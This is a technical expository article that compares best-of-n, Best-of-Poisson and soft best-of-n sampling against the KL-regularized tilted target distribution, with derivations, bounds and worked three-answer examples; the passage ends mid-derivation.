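# Selecting among sampled candidates: overshooting and undershooting a KL-regularized alignment target

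## What is a KL-regularized target, and what does it mean to miss it?

A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, so it can give different answers to the same request. Much of alignment work consists of moving probability towards better answers. Developers can do this by training the model further, or they can leave the model as it is, draw several candidate answers, score each of them, and return one that scored well. The returned answer is still random, so the selection rule has its own output distribution, which may be closer to the original model's than the user intended, or further from it.

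Specifying what the user intended requires a base model and a reward model. The base model, written P, generates the candidates. For a fixed request, P(x) is the probability that it returns the complete output x. The reward model r gives each output a number, with higher numbers for preferable outputs. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the number may reflect human preferences or whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct.

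### Why not just maximize the reward?

The obvious aim would be the highest possible expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong. If one output has the highest reward, the best distribution by that standard returns this output every time and nothing else. They call this distribution collapse, and they argue that it would be a defect even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a model that can write only one story is not much of a story writer. (They concede that for translation or summarization a user may really want only the single best output, but think a full distribution is useful there too, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.)

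Another reason to stay near the base model is that the reward model's scores are less meaningful for outputs very different from those it saw in training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment in training language models on human judgments, penalized distance from the starting model partly for this reason.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution Q and the base model P it is

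KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log( Q(x) / P(x) ),

that is, the average under Q of the log of how much more likely Q makes an output than P does. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q ever returns something that P never would. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A distribution that always returns an output to which P gives probability 1/20 is log 20, or about 3.0 nats, from P. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) are in general different numbers.

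### The objective and its solution

Putting reward and distance together gives the KL-regularized objective. Among all distributions Q, find the one that maximizes

E_Q(r) − KL(Q‖P)/β,

where E_Q(r) is the expected reward under Q. The inverse temperature β sets the exchange rate: each nat of divergence costs 1/β units of reward, so a large β makes distance cheap. (Many papers write β for the penalty coefficient itself, which is 1/β here.)

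The solution takes a few lines of algebra, and the version in Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, is about as short as it gets. Write r(x) as (1/β)·log exp(βr(x)) and merge it with the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

E_Q(r) − KL(Q‖P)/β = (1/β) · Σ Q(x) · log( P(x)·exp(βr(x)) / Q(x) ).

The numerator P(x)·exp(βr(x)) looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution T:

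T(x) = P(x)·exp(βr(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ P(x)·exp(βr(x)).

Now replace the numerator by Z·T(x). The log Z comes out of the sum, and what remains is a KL divergence:

E_Q(r) − KL(Q‖P)/β = (1/β)·log Z − KL(Q‖T)/β.

Only the last term depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when Q equals T. T is therefore the unique maximizer and the target for all comparisons. It is also called the tilted distribution, because it tilts P towards high reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with P as the prior and exp(βr(x)) as the evidence.

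The same line of algebra yields a second result for free. The best attainable value of the objective is (1/β)·log Z, and a sampler whose outputs follow Q falls short of it by exactly

KL(Q‖T)/β.

This equality is exact, so doing well on the objective is the same task as sampling accurately from T. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identity to sequences of decisions, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it to generators that turn random noise into an output in a few steps. For these generators, one can tilt either the outputs or the noise that produces them, and Z is the same either way. The derivation requires Z and the expectations to be finite, which is always true when there are finitely many outputs.

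Each β ≥ 0 defines a target. At β = 0 the target is the base model P, and as β grows without limit, the target approaches pure reward maximization over the outputs that P can produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that no distribution with the same KL divergence from P has a higher expected reward than the target.

A developer need not aim for T. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training language models on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning, found that a KL penalty mostly hindered training, since the model was supposed to end up far from where it started. Exponentiating a reward is also only one way to turn a preference into a distribution. For a hard requirement, such as never producing a curse word, Korbak and colleagues would remove the outputs that violate it from P and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The exponential tilt is the standard choice when the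 reward is a matter of degree and the base model's variety is worth keeping.

### Three answers, worked by hand

To check all of this, suppose the base model has only three possible answers, with probabilities P = (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) and rewards r = (0.016, 0.164, 0.820), so the best answer is the rarest. The example comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), and Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026) reuse it in *ExpBoN* at a temperature of 0.5 (β = 2).

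The tilting factors exp(2r) are 1.033, 1.388 and 5.155. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.774, 0.278 and 0.258. These sum to Z = 1.310, and dividing by Z gives the target:

T = (0.591, 0.212, 0.197).

The tilt has roughly quadrupled the probability of the rare good answer, and nearly all of the increase came from the common poor one. The second answer's probability hardly changed because its tilting factor, 1.388, is close to the average factor Z. An output gains probability if its factor is above Z and loses it if below.

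Expected reward under the target is 0.591·0.016 + 0.212·0.164 + 0.197·0.820, or about 0.206, against 0.086 under the base model. For the KL divergence there is a shortcut, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives by substituting T into the definition:

KL(T‖P) = β·E_T(r) − log Z.

The KL distance here is 0.411 − 0.270, or about 0.141 nats. At half a unit of reward per nat, the penalty is 0.071, which leaves an objective value of 0.135. The formula (1/β)·log Z gives the same value.

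A different β would have produced quite a different target. At β = 1 the expected reward is 0.130 and the divergence is 0.024, while at β = 4 they are 0.464 and 0.933. Both rise as β increases. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of sampling-based control, shows that the divergence grows with β at a rate of β times the variance of the reward under the target, so it keeps growing as long as the target gives probability to outputs with different rewards.

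### Why nobody samples the target directly

Computing T for three answers takes about a minute, but for a real model the sum Z runs over every possible output. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens each.

Finding the outputs that the tilt favours when P rarely returns them is perhaps harder than computing Z. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that Z depends only on how often each level of reward occurs under the base model, so anyone who knows those frequencies can compute Z without listing the outputs. But knowing Z does not produce a sample. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove that for any method that can only draw from the base model and score finished outputs, the number of scores needed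 in the worst case grows in proportion to the largest ratio T(x)/P(x). *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for training, where an algorithm needs more samples if the base model gives good responses little probability.

*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) describes a way to sample exactly from T with a language model, in principle. Suppose we knew, for any partial answer, the average of exp(βr) over all the ways the base model might finish it. We could then sample from T one token at a time, multiplying the base model's probability for each next token by the average for the partial answer that includes that token. The work would grow only in proportion to the length of the answer. But computing these averages exactly is typically intractable too, so in practice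 people train a model to estimate them.

The remaining option is to approximate T, either by retraining the model's weights so that its distribution comes close to T, or by drawing candidates from P and selecting one. Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest reward out of n, and soft best-of-n picks one of the n at random with probability proportional to exp(βr). Both rules are appealing largely because they don't require a formula for P or a value for Z, but in general neither returns an exact sample from T.

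### Overshoot and undershoot

The induced distribution of a selection rule is the distribution of the one output it returns, averaged over the random draw of candidates. We average because the rule can only return one of the candidates it is given, so a single batch provides little information about how close the rule comes to T. With n = 1, every rule that returns one of its candidates induces P, because there is only one candidate to return.

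An induced distribution Q overshoots the target T when it has more expected reward, or more KL divergence from the base model P, than T. It undershoots when it has less of either. Expected reward and divergence from P are separate measures, and KL(Q‖T), the quantity in the loss identity, is a third. The table gives all three for some simple distributions in the three-answer example at β = 2.

| Distribution Q | Expected reward | KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖T) | Objective |
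|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target T | 0.206 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Base model P | 0.086 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Always the third answer | 0.820 | 2.996 | 1.626 | −0.678 |
| Always the second answer | 0.164 | 1.609 | 1.551 | −0.641 |
| Never the second answer: (0.764, 0, 0.236) | 0.206 | 0.380 | 0.239 | 0.016 |

The base model undershoots the target in both reward and KL divergence, and always giving the best answer, the third, overshoots it in both. The overshoot is far worse under this objective. It raises reward by 0.614 over the target but adds 2.85 nats of divergence, and at 0.5 per nat the added penalty is about 1.4.

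The last two rows are harder to classify. Always giving the second answer undershoots in reward but overshoots in divergence, because it moves far from P in the wrong direction. Never giving the second answer matches the target's expected reward, so anyone who looked only at average scores would wrongly conclude that it had hit the target. It loses most of the objective value that T achieves.

One equation ties the three readings together. It follows from the loss identity and the shortcut for KL(T‖P):

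KL(Q‖T) = ( KL(Q‖P) − KL(T‖P) ) − β·( E_Q(r) − E_T(r) ).

The left side cannot be negative, so any excess of reward over the target must come with an excess of divergence at least β times as large. It is therefore impossible to overshoot in reward while undershooting in divergence, but the opposite can happen, as the second answer shows. For a real model, expected reward is by far the easiest of the three to estimate, since it only requires averaging the scores of returned outputs, but it can match its target value even when the distribution is wrong.

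Comparisons between published results should account for the direction of the divergence, because the two directions can give very different values. For the distribution Q that never gives the second answer, KL(Q‖T) is 0.239, but KL(T‖Q) is infinite because the target gives that answer 21% of its probability. The main bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is on KL(T‖Q), the reverse of the quantity in the loss identity, while Liu and colleagues bound both.

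### Missing the target and having the wrong target

So far we have treated r as the true reward. In practice, r is a proxy reward, the score from a reward model, used because the true reward is impractical to obtain for every output. Dandapanthula and colleagues give the example of a true reward that requires a physician to review a drafted clinical note.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from approximating it, and point out that either can go wrong without the other. A sampler may miss the target T, meaning that its induced distribution differs from T. It may also match T exactly when T itself is wrong because the proxy reward that defines it is wrong.

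The loss identity covers both cases. Let T_true be the target built from the true reward, and T_proxy the one built from the proxy. Measured by the true objective, a sampler loses KL(Q‖T_true)/β, so even a perfect sampler of the proxy target loses KL(T_proxy‖T_true)/β, which drawing more candidates cannot reduce. Liu and colleagues test this on the three answers, using (0.116, 0.164, 0.720) as the proxy for the original rewards. At β = 2, a perfect sampler of the proxy target would return the best answer 14.7% of the time instead of 19.7%, with an expected true reward of 0.163 instead of 0.206.

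*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly divides the error of trained models into two parts. Error from imperfect fitting can vanish with more data under suitable conditions, but error from the objective can remain even when the fit is perfect. For selection rules, the number of candidates corresponds to the amount of data. Liu and colleagues designed their method to approach the proxy target quickly, but they warn that the extra speed need not improve the true reward when the proxy is badly wrong. In that case, a sampler that undershoots the target can even achieve a higher true reward than one that hits it.

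## What distribution does best-of-n sample from?

Best-of-n samples from a distribution that depends only on n, the base model, and the order in which the reward model ranks the outputs. We can write this distribution exactly, and it has no temperature parameter.

It helps to replace each output's reward by its quantile. Let F(x) be the probability that a fresh draw from P scores no higher than x, so an output with F(x) = 0.9 is at least as good as 90% of what the base model produces. Suppose for now that rewards vary continuously, so that ties never happen. The quantile of a single draw is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the rewards look like. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives a density of n·u^(n−1), against a density of 1 for a single draw. Outputs with the same reward keep their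 relative proportions, since the rule has no way to tell them apart, and so

Q(x)/P(x) = n·F(x)^(n−1).

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) give a formal proof in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. With n = 4, the very best outputs are four times as likely as under the base model, a median output is half as likely, and an output at the tenth percentile is 1/250 as likely.

A language model has a discrete set of outputs, and the formula changes slightly. Write F⁻(x) for the probability that a draw scores strictly lower than x. The top score among n draws is at most r(x) with probability F(x)^n, and strictly below r(x) with probability F⁻(x)^n. If all rewards are distinct, the difference is the probability of returning x:

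Q(x) = F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive this form in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If several outputs share a reward, the difference is the total probability that best-of-n selects one of them, and breaking ties at random divides that probability among them in proportion to P.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) factors the discrete formula into P(x)·F(x)^(n−1) times a correction between 1 and n. The correction is 1 for the worst output, which best-of-n returns only if all n draws produce it. It is close to n for a good output so improbable that a batch rarely contains it twice. Most long texts are like this, so the continuous formula usually describes them well. When Sessa and colleagues trained models to imitate best-of-n directly, they found that the correction made little difference and dropped it.

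### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

In the continuous case, KL(Q‖P) is the average of log( n·F(x)^(n−1) ) over the returned outputs, or log n + (n−1)·E_Q(log F). The remaining average is easy. Under best-of-n, −log F exceeds t with probability exp(−nt), so it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Therefore

KL(Q‖P) = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. The formula does not depend on the base model or the reward, so a researcher can plot reward against divergence without estimating any probabilities.

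At least six papers, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated the formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good answer with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Its divergence from the model can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the divergence when the good answer is always returned. The formula, however, grows without bound as n increases. At n = 10 it gives 1.40 nats, about twice the true value of 0.685.

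Mroueh (2024) explains in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* why the error always goes in this direction. We can imagine producing each output in two steps, first drawing a continuous quantile and then looking up the output that belongs to it. The formula is exact for the quantile. Looking up the output merges many quantiles into one output, and by the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. The formula is also exact for the output when the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and no two outputs share a reward.

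How much this matters depends on how often samples repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from P match. This probability is negligible for a long essay, but for a multiple-choice answer, or a short reply that the model is nearly certain of, it is high enough that the bound allows a large error. The error does become large in these cases once n is well above 1/P(x), where x is the best output.

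For such cases they propose an estimator that needs only n and the base model's probability ε for the returned output:

(1−ε)^n · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1−ε)^n ] · log( [ 1 − (1−ε)^n ] / ε ).

The value varies from batch to batch, so one averages it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the average is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture. In the three-answer example from the previous section, with n = 4, the average is 0.515 nats, compared with a true divergence of 0.425 and 0.636 from the simple formula. The estimator therefore removes slightly more than half of the formula's error.

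### A target for a different reward

The density ratio n·F^(n−1) can be rewritten as n·exp( (n−1)·log F ). This has exactly the form of a tilted distribution. As Sessa and colleagues point out, best-of-n is the solution of a KL-regularized problem in which the reward is log F, the logarithm of the quantile, and the inverse temperature is

β = n − 1.

The penalty coefficient is 1/(n−1). The match is exact for continuous rewards, and it holds for discrete rewards once a small correction is added to the reward.

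A lemma in *InfAlign* (2024) implies that any distribution at a finite KL divergence from P is the optimum for some reward, namely a multiple of its own log-ratio to P, so being optimal for some reward does not distinguish best-of-n. The reward that best-of-n optimizes, log F, depends only on ranks, so squaring all the (positive) rewards or taking their logarithms doesn't change it. It is also very steep at the bottom. Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases log F as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so best-of-n does much more to avoid bad outputs than to find exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make best-of-n more robust to flaws in the reward model.

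The target T, on the other hand, depends on the size of the reward gaps. Best-of-n matches the target for the raw reward at some β only if log F is a linear function of r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for continuous rewards, this requires a maximum reward b and a shortfall b − r that follows an exponential distribution under the base model. If the mean shortfall is s, then best-of-n matches the target at β = (n−1)/s for every n.

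Rewards with only two levels, such as correct and incorrect, are another exception, since two points always lie on a straight line. Such rewards are rather common. In the coin-like example of Beirami and colleagues, if the good answer has reward 1 and the bad one 0, best-of-n is exactly the target at β = log(2^n − 1).

### Uniform and bell-shaped rewards

When the condition fails, best-of-n can still come very close to the target. For example, if rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model, then r = F. The output of best-of-9 then has mean reward 9/10 and, by the formula, a divergence of log 9 − 8/9 ≈ 1.308.

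For the target T at β = 10, the normalizer Z is (e^10 − 1)/10, or about 2,202.5. The mean reward E_T(r) is e^10/(e^10 − 1) − 1/10, or about 0.90005, so the divergence β·E_T(r) − log Z is about 1.303 nats. Q and T are almost the same, with KL(Q‖T) at 0.006 nats.

The two distributions are close because log F is nearly linear near the top of the reward range, where log u ≈ u − 1 and best-of-9 takes almost all of its outputs. The remaining difference is in the lower half of the range, which contains 0.7% of the target's outputs but only 0.2% of best-of-9's. The curvature of log F matters more with fewer candidates. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.193 nats, while a target with the same mean reward has 0.173.

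Best-of-n matches the target less closely when rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 than when they are uniform. Tilting by exp(βr) shifts the normal curve to mean β without changing its width, at a KL divergence of β²/2 from the original. Best-of-n also raises the mean, but it narrows the curve. The best of 10 draws has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of about 0.59. Its divergence is 1.40 nats, compared with 1.18 for the target with the same mean.

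This excess grows with n, from 0.22 nats at n = 10 to 0.47 at n = 100 and 0.66 at n = 1,000. When the means agree, the excess equals KL(Q‖T), and no other β brings the target closer. The weight the target gives an output keeps growing further into the upper tail, but the density ratio of best-of-n can never exceed n. To reach the same average, best-of-n must put more weight than the target does on good but unexceptional rewards.

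### The three answers again

The three-answer example shows a much larger miss. The base probabilities were (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), so the quantiles F are 0.75, 0.95 and 1, and best-of-n returns the answers with probabilities

( 0.75^n, 0.95^n − 0.75^n, 1 − 0.95^n ).

The table compares three values of n with the target at β = 2. Its last column gives the smallest divergence any distribution with the same expected reward could have, which is the divergence of the target with that expected reward.

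| Distribution | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖T) | Least KL for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, β = 2 | (0.591, 0.212, 0.197) | 0.206 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Best-of-2 | (0.563, 0.340, 0.098) | 0.145 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Best-of-4 | (0.316, 0.498, 0.185) | 0.239 | 0.425 | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| Best-of-10 | (0.056, 0.542, 0.401) | 0.419 | 1.231 | 0.663 | 0.761 |

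Best-of-2 undershoots the target in both reward and divergence, and best-of-4 overshoots it in both. Best-of-3 undershoots it in expected reward, at 0.195, and overshoots it in divergence, at 0.246. So no n hits this target. Adjusting β doesn't help either, because the second answer has at most about 21% of the probability under any target on the path, and best-of-4 gives it 50%.

Best-of-4 returns the top answer slightly less often than the target does. Its reward is higher only because it moves so much probability from the worst answer to the mediocre one, which gains little reward per nat of KL divergence. Under the objective at β = 2, best-of-4 scores 0.027, which is worse than the 0.086 the base model scores with a single draw. Best-of-2 scores 0.103, which is only a third of the possible gain over the base model, but no other n above 1 improves on the base model at all.

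Best-of-4 would be a correct solution to the problem if the rewards were −0.288, 0.304 and 0.437, which we get by dividing log(Q/P) by n − 1 = 3. With these implied rewards, the second answer lies 82% of the way from the worst to the best, compared with 18% under the original rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The two differ because best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the answers, which doesn't show that the second answer is nearly as poor as the worst.

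If the second answer had a reward of 0.81 instead of 0.164, the target at β = 2 would be (0.379, 0.495, 0.126). The best-of-4 distribution would not change, and it would approximate this target fairly well.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses this example to show that best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence until n is around 50. By then its divergence is 2.62 nats, compared with a minimum of 2.55 for the same reward. The gap is small mostly because both distributions give the top answer more than 90% of the time, which leaves little room for them to differ.

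### Does the gap disappear for long outputs?

Some theoretical results show that best-of-n and the KL-regularized target become equivalent. The first is by Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, who wanted to explain why best-of-n performs so well in practice. They assume the model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and an output's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They set n = exp(mδ) for a fixed δ, and compare best-of-n with the target whose divergence from P is mδ. As m grows, KL(Q‖T)/m tends to zero.

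Roughly, both methods return texts with the same token frequencies. A long text is most likely to reach a given average reward with one particular set of token frequencies, and nearly all long texts that reach that reward have those frequencies, whichever rule selected them.

Independent tokens are a poor model of language. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, and to rewards that add up over neighbouring contexts. The conclusion has the same form, again with n = exp(mδ) and the divergence divided by m. A typical reward model scores the answer as a whole, so the assumption about rewards is perhaps now less realistic than the one about tokens.

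Neither theorem is very reassuring for the values of n that people use. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer requires n = exp(10), or about 22,000 candidates, and a 500-token answer requires about 5 × 10^21. If n stays at 16 as answers get longer, the budget per token approaches zero, and the theorems no longer apply.

Dividing the divergence by the length m also hides how the whole-output distributions drift apart as n grows. The sum of many token rewards is roughly bell-shaped, and for bell-shaped rewards the divergence from even the closest target rose from 0.22 nats at n = 10 to 0.66 nats at n = 1,000. This growth is consistent with the theorems because it is slow enough to vanish when divided by m.

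In a two-token example by Yang and colleagues, the KL-regularized target keeps the tokens independent, but best-of-2 makes them dependent. Best-of-2 returns the top token in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would return the top token in both 11.2% of the time, but it does so only 7.8% of the time.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. If rewards lie between −M and M, and β is the inverse temperature at which the target's divergence from P equals log n, then

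KL(Q‖T) ≤ √(2π) · M·β · ( exp(2Mβ) − 1 ) / √n.

The bound may not shrink as n grows, despite the √n in its denominator, because β also increases with n and appears in an exponential. For the three answers at n = 4, after centring the rewards, β is about 4.75 and the bound is more than 100 nats, while the true value is 0.6.

Numerical experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues drew random base models and random rewards, and found that for n up to 1,000, KL(Q‖T) never exceeded 0.01 with more than 1,000 possible outputs and stayed below 0.5 with fewer than 10. The shape of the rewards may explain part of this. Their reward is the logarithm of a random probability, and if one generates those probabilities by normalizing uniform random numbers, the shortfall from the maximum is close to exponential, the case in which best-of-n and the target coincide. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study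 a discrete version of that case, with d equally likely outputs and rewards that increase with the logarithm of rank. The divergence falls as 1/d², and is about 0.002 when n and d are both 10. So having many possible outputs removes the error that comes from discreteness, but not the error that comes from a reward distribution of the wrong shape.

### Drawing a random number of candidates

Because n must be a whole number, best-of-n can reach only separate points along the path of targets, even where it follows that path closely. With continuous rewards, the KL divergence from the base model rises from 0 at n = 1 to 0.193 nats at n = 2, and best-of-n cannot produce a value in between.

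*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes a remedy called Best-of-Poisson. For each request, the sampler draws n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 candidates, and returns the best. The extra candidate ensures there is something to return when n′ = 0. The sampler generates μ + 1 candidates on average, and μ can be any positive number.

The induced distribution again follows from asking when all candidates fall below a quantile u. The guaranteed candidate does so with probability u. The others all do so with probability u^n′, which averages to exp(−μ(1−u)) over the Poisson distribution. Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density

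(μu + 1) · exp( μ(u−1) ).

This is an exponential tilt in u multiplied by a factor that changes comparatively slowly. For uniform rewards, the target is exactly an exponential tilt in u. The mean reward is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ². According to the paper, the divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the target with the same mean reward by at most 0.007 nats, but the paper's formulas give a maximum excess of about 0.0007, near μ = 3.5. To match the mean reward of best-of-9, Best-of-Poisson needs 9.9 candidates on average, and its excess divergence is then 0.0001 nats, compared with 0.006 for best-of-9.

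The paper argues that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because one can always convert rewards to quantiles. But the conversion matters when comparing with the target, since it replaces a tilt by exp(βr) with a tilt by exp(βF). Best-of-Poisson is close to optimal for the tilt by exp(βF) and, like best-of-n, ignores reward gaps. With an average of four candidates in the three-answer example, it returns the answers with probabilities (0.354, 0.463, 0.182), so the second answer is still more than twice as common as under the target at β = 2. Correcting this requires a selection rule that uses the reward values themselves.

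## Why does soft best-of-n fall short of its target, and can another rule reach it?

Soft best-of-n gives each of the n candidates a weight w = exp(βr), where r is its reward, and returns a candidate with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Statisticians call this sampling-importance-resampling. At β = 0 the shares are equal and the output follows P. As β grows without limit, the rule becomes best-of-n. If β stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution converges to the target T.

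When soft best-of-n runs at the target's own β, it converges to the target T as n grows. For any finite n, though, it undershoots T in both expected reward and KL divergence from P, unless all the rewards are equal.

### The induced distribution

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives the distribution exactly. Any of the n candidates could turn out to be x and win, and by symmetry all n cases are equally likely. It is enough to work out the probability that the first candidate is x and wins, and multiply by n:

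Q(x) = P(x) · E[ n·w(x) / ( w(x) + W₂ + … + Wₙ ) ].

Here W₂ to Wₙ are the weights of the other n − 1 candidates, and the expectation is over their random draw. The target is T(x) = P(x)·w(x)/Z, where Z is the average weight under P. Soft best-of-n therefore replaces Z by the average weight of a small batch, and this batch always includes x itself. Dividing one formula by the other gives

Q(x)/T(x) = E[ n·Z / ( w(x) + W₂ + … + Wₙ ) ].

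The candidate's own weight now appears only in the denominator, so the ratio falls as the reward rises. A high-reward candidate increases the total that its own weight is divided by. Since Q and T both sum to 1, Q must be above T for low rewards and below it for high ones, which makes Q's expected reward too low.

The KL divergence from the base model is also too low. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that KL(Q‖P) is at most KL(T‖P) for every n, even if the rewards are unbounded. They show that Q(x)/P(x) lies between T(x)/P(x) and a number that is the same for every x, and that pulling the ratios together in this way can only reduce the divergence.

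There is also a shorter argument. By rearranging the definitions,

KL(T‖P) − KL(Q‖P) = KL(T‖Q) + E_T( log(Q/P) ) − E_Q( log(Q/P) ).

The ratio Q/P increases with the reward, and T puts more probability on high rewards than Q does, so the last two terms together cannot be negative. The shortfall in divergence is therefore at least KL(T‖Q).

The table shows the effect in the three-answer example at β = 2.

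| Distribution | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖T) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.591, 0.212, 0.197) | 0.206 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Soft best-of-2 | (0.703, 0.216, 0.081) | 0.113 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.108 |
| Soft best-of-4 | (0.664, 0.220, 0.116) | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| Soft best-of-10 | (0.626, 0.218, 0.155) | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.006 | 0.132 |

Soft best-of-n undershoots the target in all three rows, but it scores higher on the objective than best-of-n with the same number of candidates. With four candidates, soft best-of-n scores 0.123 and best-of-n scores 0.027.

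Soft best-of-4 at β = 2 is also very close to the target for a smaller β. The target at β ≈ 1.2 has the same expected reward, and its divergence from P is only about 0.0002 nats lower. The matching target has β ≈ 0.7 with two candidates and β ≈ 1.6 with ten. In this example, the sampler behaves roughly as if β were smaller, and setting a larger β can often make up the difference.

No β can raise Q(x)/P(x) above n, because a candidate's share of the weight is at most 1. The target returns the third answer 19.7% of the time, but a batch of four contains it only 18.5% of the time, so no β can make soft best-of-4 return it often enough.

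### How large can the miss be?

The main bound takes two applications of Jensen's inequality. The average of 1/y is at least 1 divided by the average of y. Applied to the formula for Q, this gives

T(x)/Q(x) ≤ 1 + ( w(x)/Z − 1 )/n.

Now take the logarithm and average over T. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of w/Z under T is 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation under P divided by their mean. Therefore

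KL(T‖Q) ≤ log( 1 + CV²/n ).

CV² is also the chi-squared divergence of T from P. In the three-answer example, CV² is 0.465, so the bound for n = 10 is 0.045 nats, while the true value is 0.0062 nats.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, CV² can be at most sinh²(β/2), and the paper turns this into a rule for choosing β. An error of at most ε is guaranteed if

β ≤ log( 1 + 4nε ).

With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, β can go up to 2.0 with 16 candidates and up to 6.0 with 1,000. The rule covers the worst-case arrangement of rewards, so it is often stricter than necessary. Doubling the number of candidates adds at most 0.7 to the permitted β, so a stronger tilt can require many more candidates.

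With rewards again between 0 and 1, the paper shows that the expected reward of soft best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most a fraction M/(M + n) of the target's expected reward, where M = exp(β)/Z − 1. No bound is needed in the other direction, because soft best-of-n never exceeds the target's expected reward.

Other results limit how far the output moves from the base model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for rewards between 0 and R,

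KL(Q‖P) ≤ log( n / ( 1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR) ) ).

This bound depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards. It is the same whether good outputs are common or rare under P, although the true divergence depends heavily on that. As n grows, the bound tends to βR, which can be far above the divergence of the target.

Phan and colleagues give a tighter upper bound on KL(Q‖P) that a developer can estimate from samples, without Z or a formula for P. The estimate is the average, over many batches, of log n minus the entropy of the batch's weight shares. In the three-answer example with n = 4, the true divergence is 0.038 nats, this bound is 0.057, and the bound from Aminian and colleagues is 0.93. The target's divergence is 0.141.

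The average can exceed the target's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Phan and colleagues searched several families of distributions and a million random pairs and found no excess above about 0.15 nats. In their tests, 16 batches were enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 gave an estimate close to the exact average.

### Is the 1/n rate tight?

The upper bound log(1 + CV²/n) on KL(T‖Q) is correct, and for large n it is close to CV²/n. But for a fixed β and a finite set of outputs, the divergence shrinks faster, like 1/n². *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is therefore wrong to claim that the 1/n rate is sharp.

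To see this, note that the total weight of the other candidates has mean (n−1)·Z and fluctuates around it. Expanding the formula for Q/T to second order in these fluctuations gives

Q(x)/T(x) = 1 + ( 1 + CV² − w(x)/Z )/n + terms of order 1/n².

The relative error in each probability is therefore of order 1/n. But these errors average to zero under T, because Q and T have the same total, and so they cancel from the KL divergence to first order. The leading term that remains is half the average squared error:

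KL(T‖Q) ≈ Var_T( w/Z ) / (2n²).

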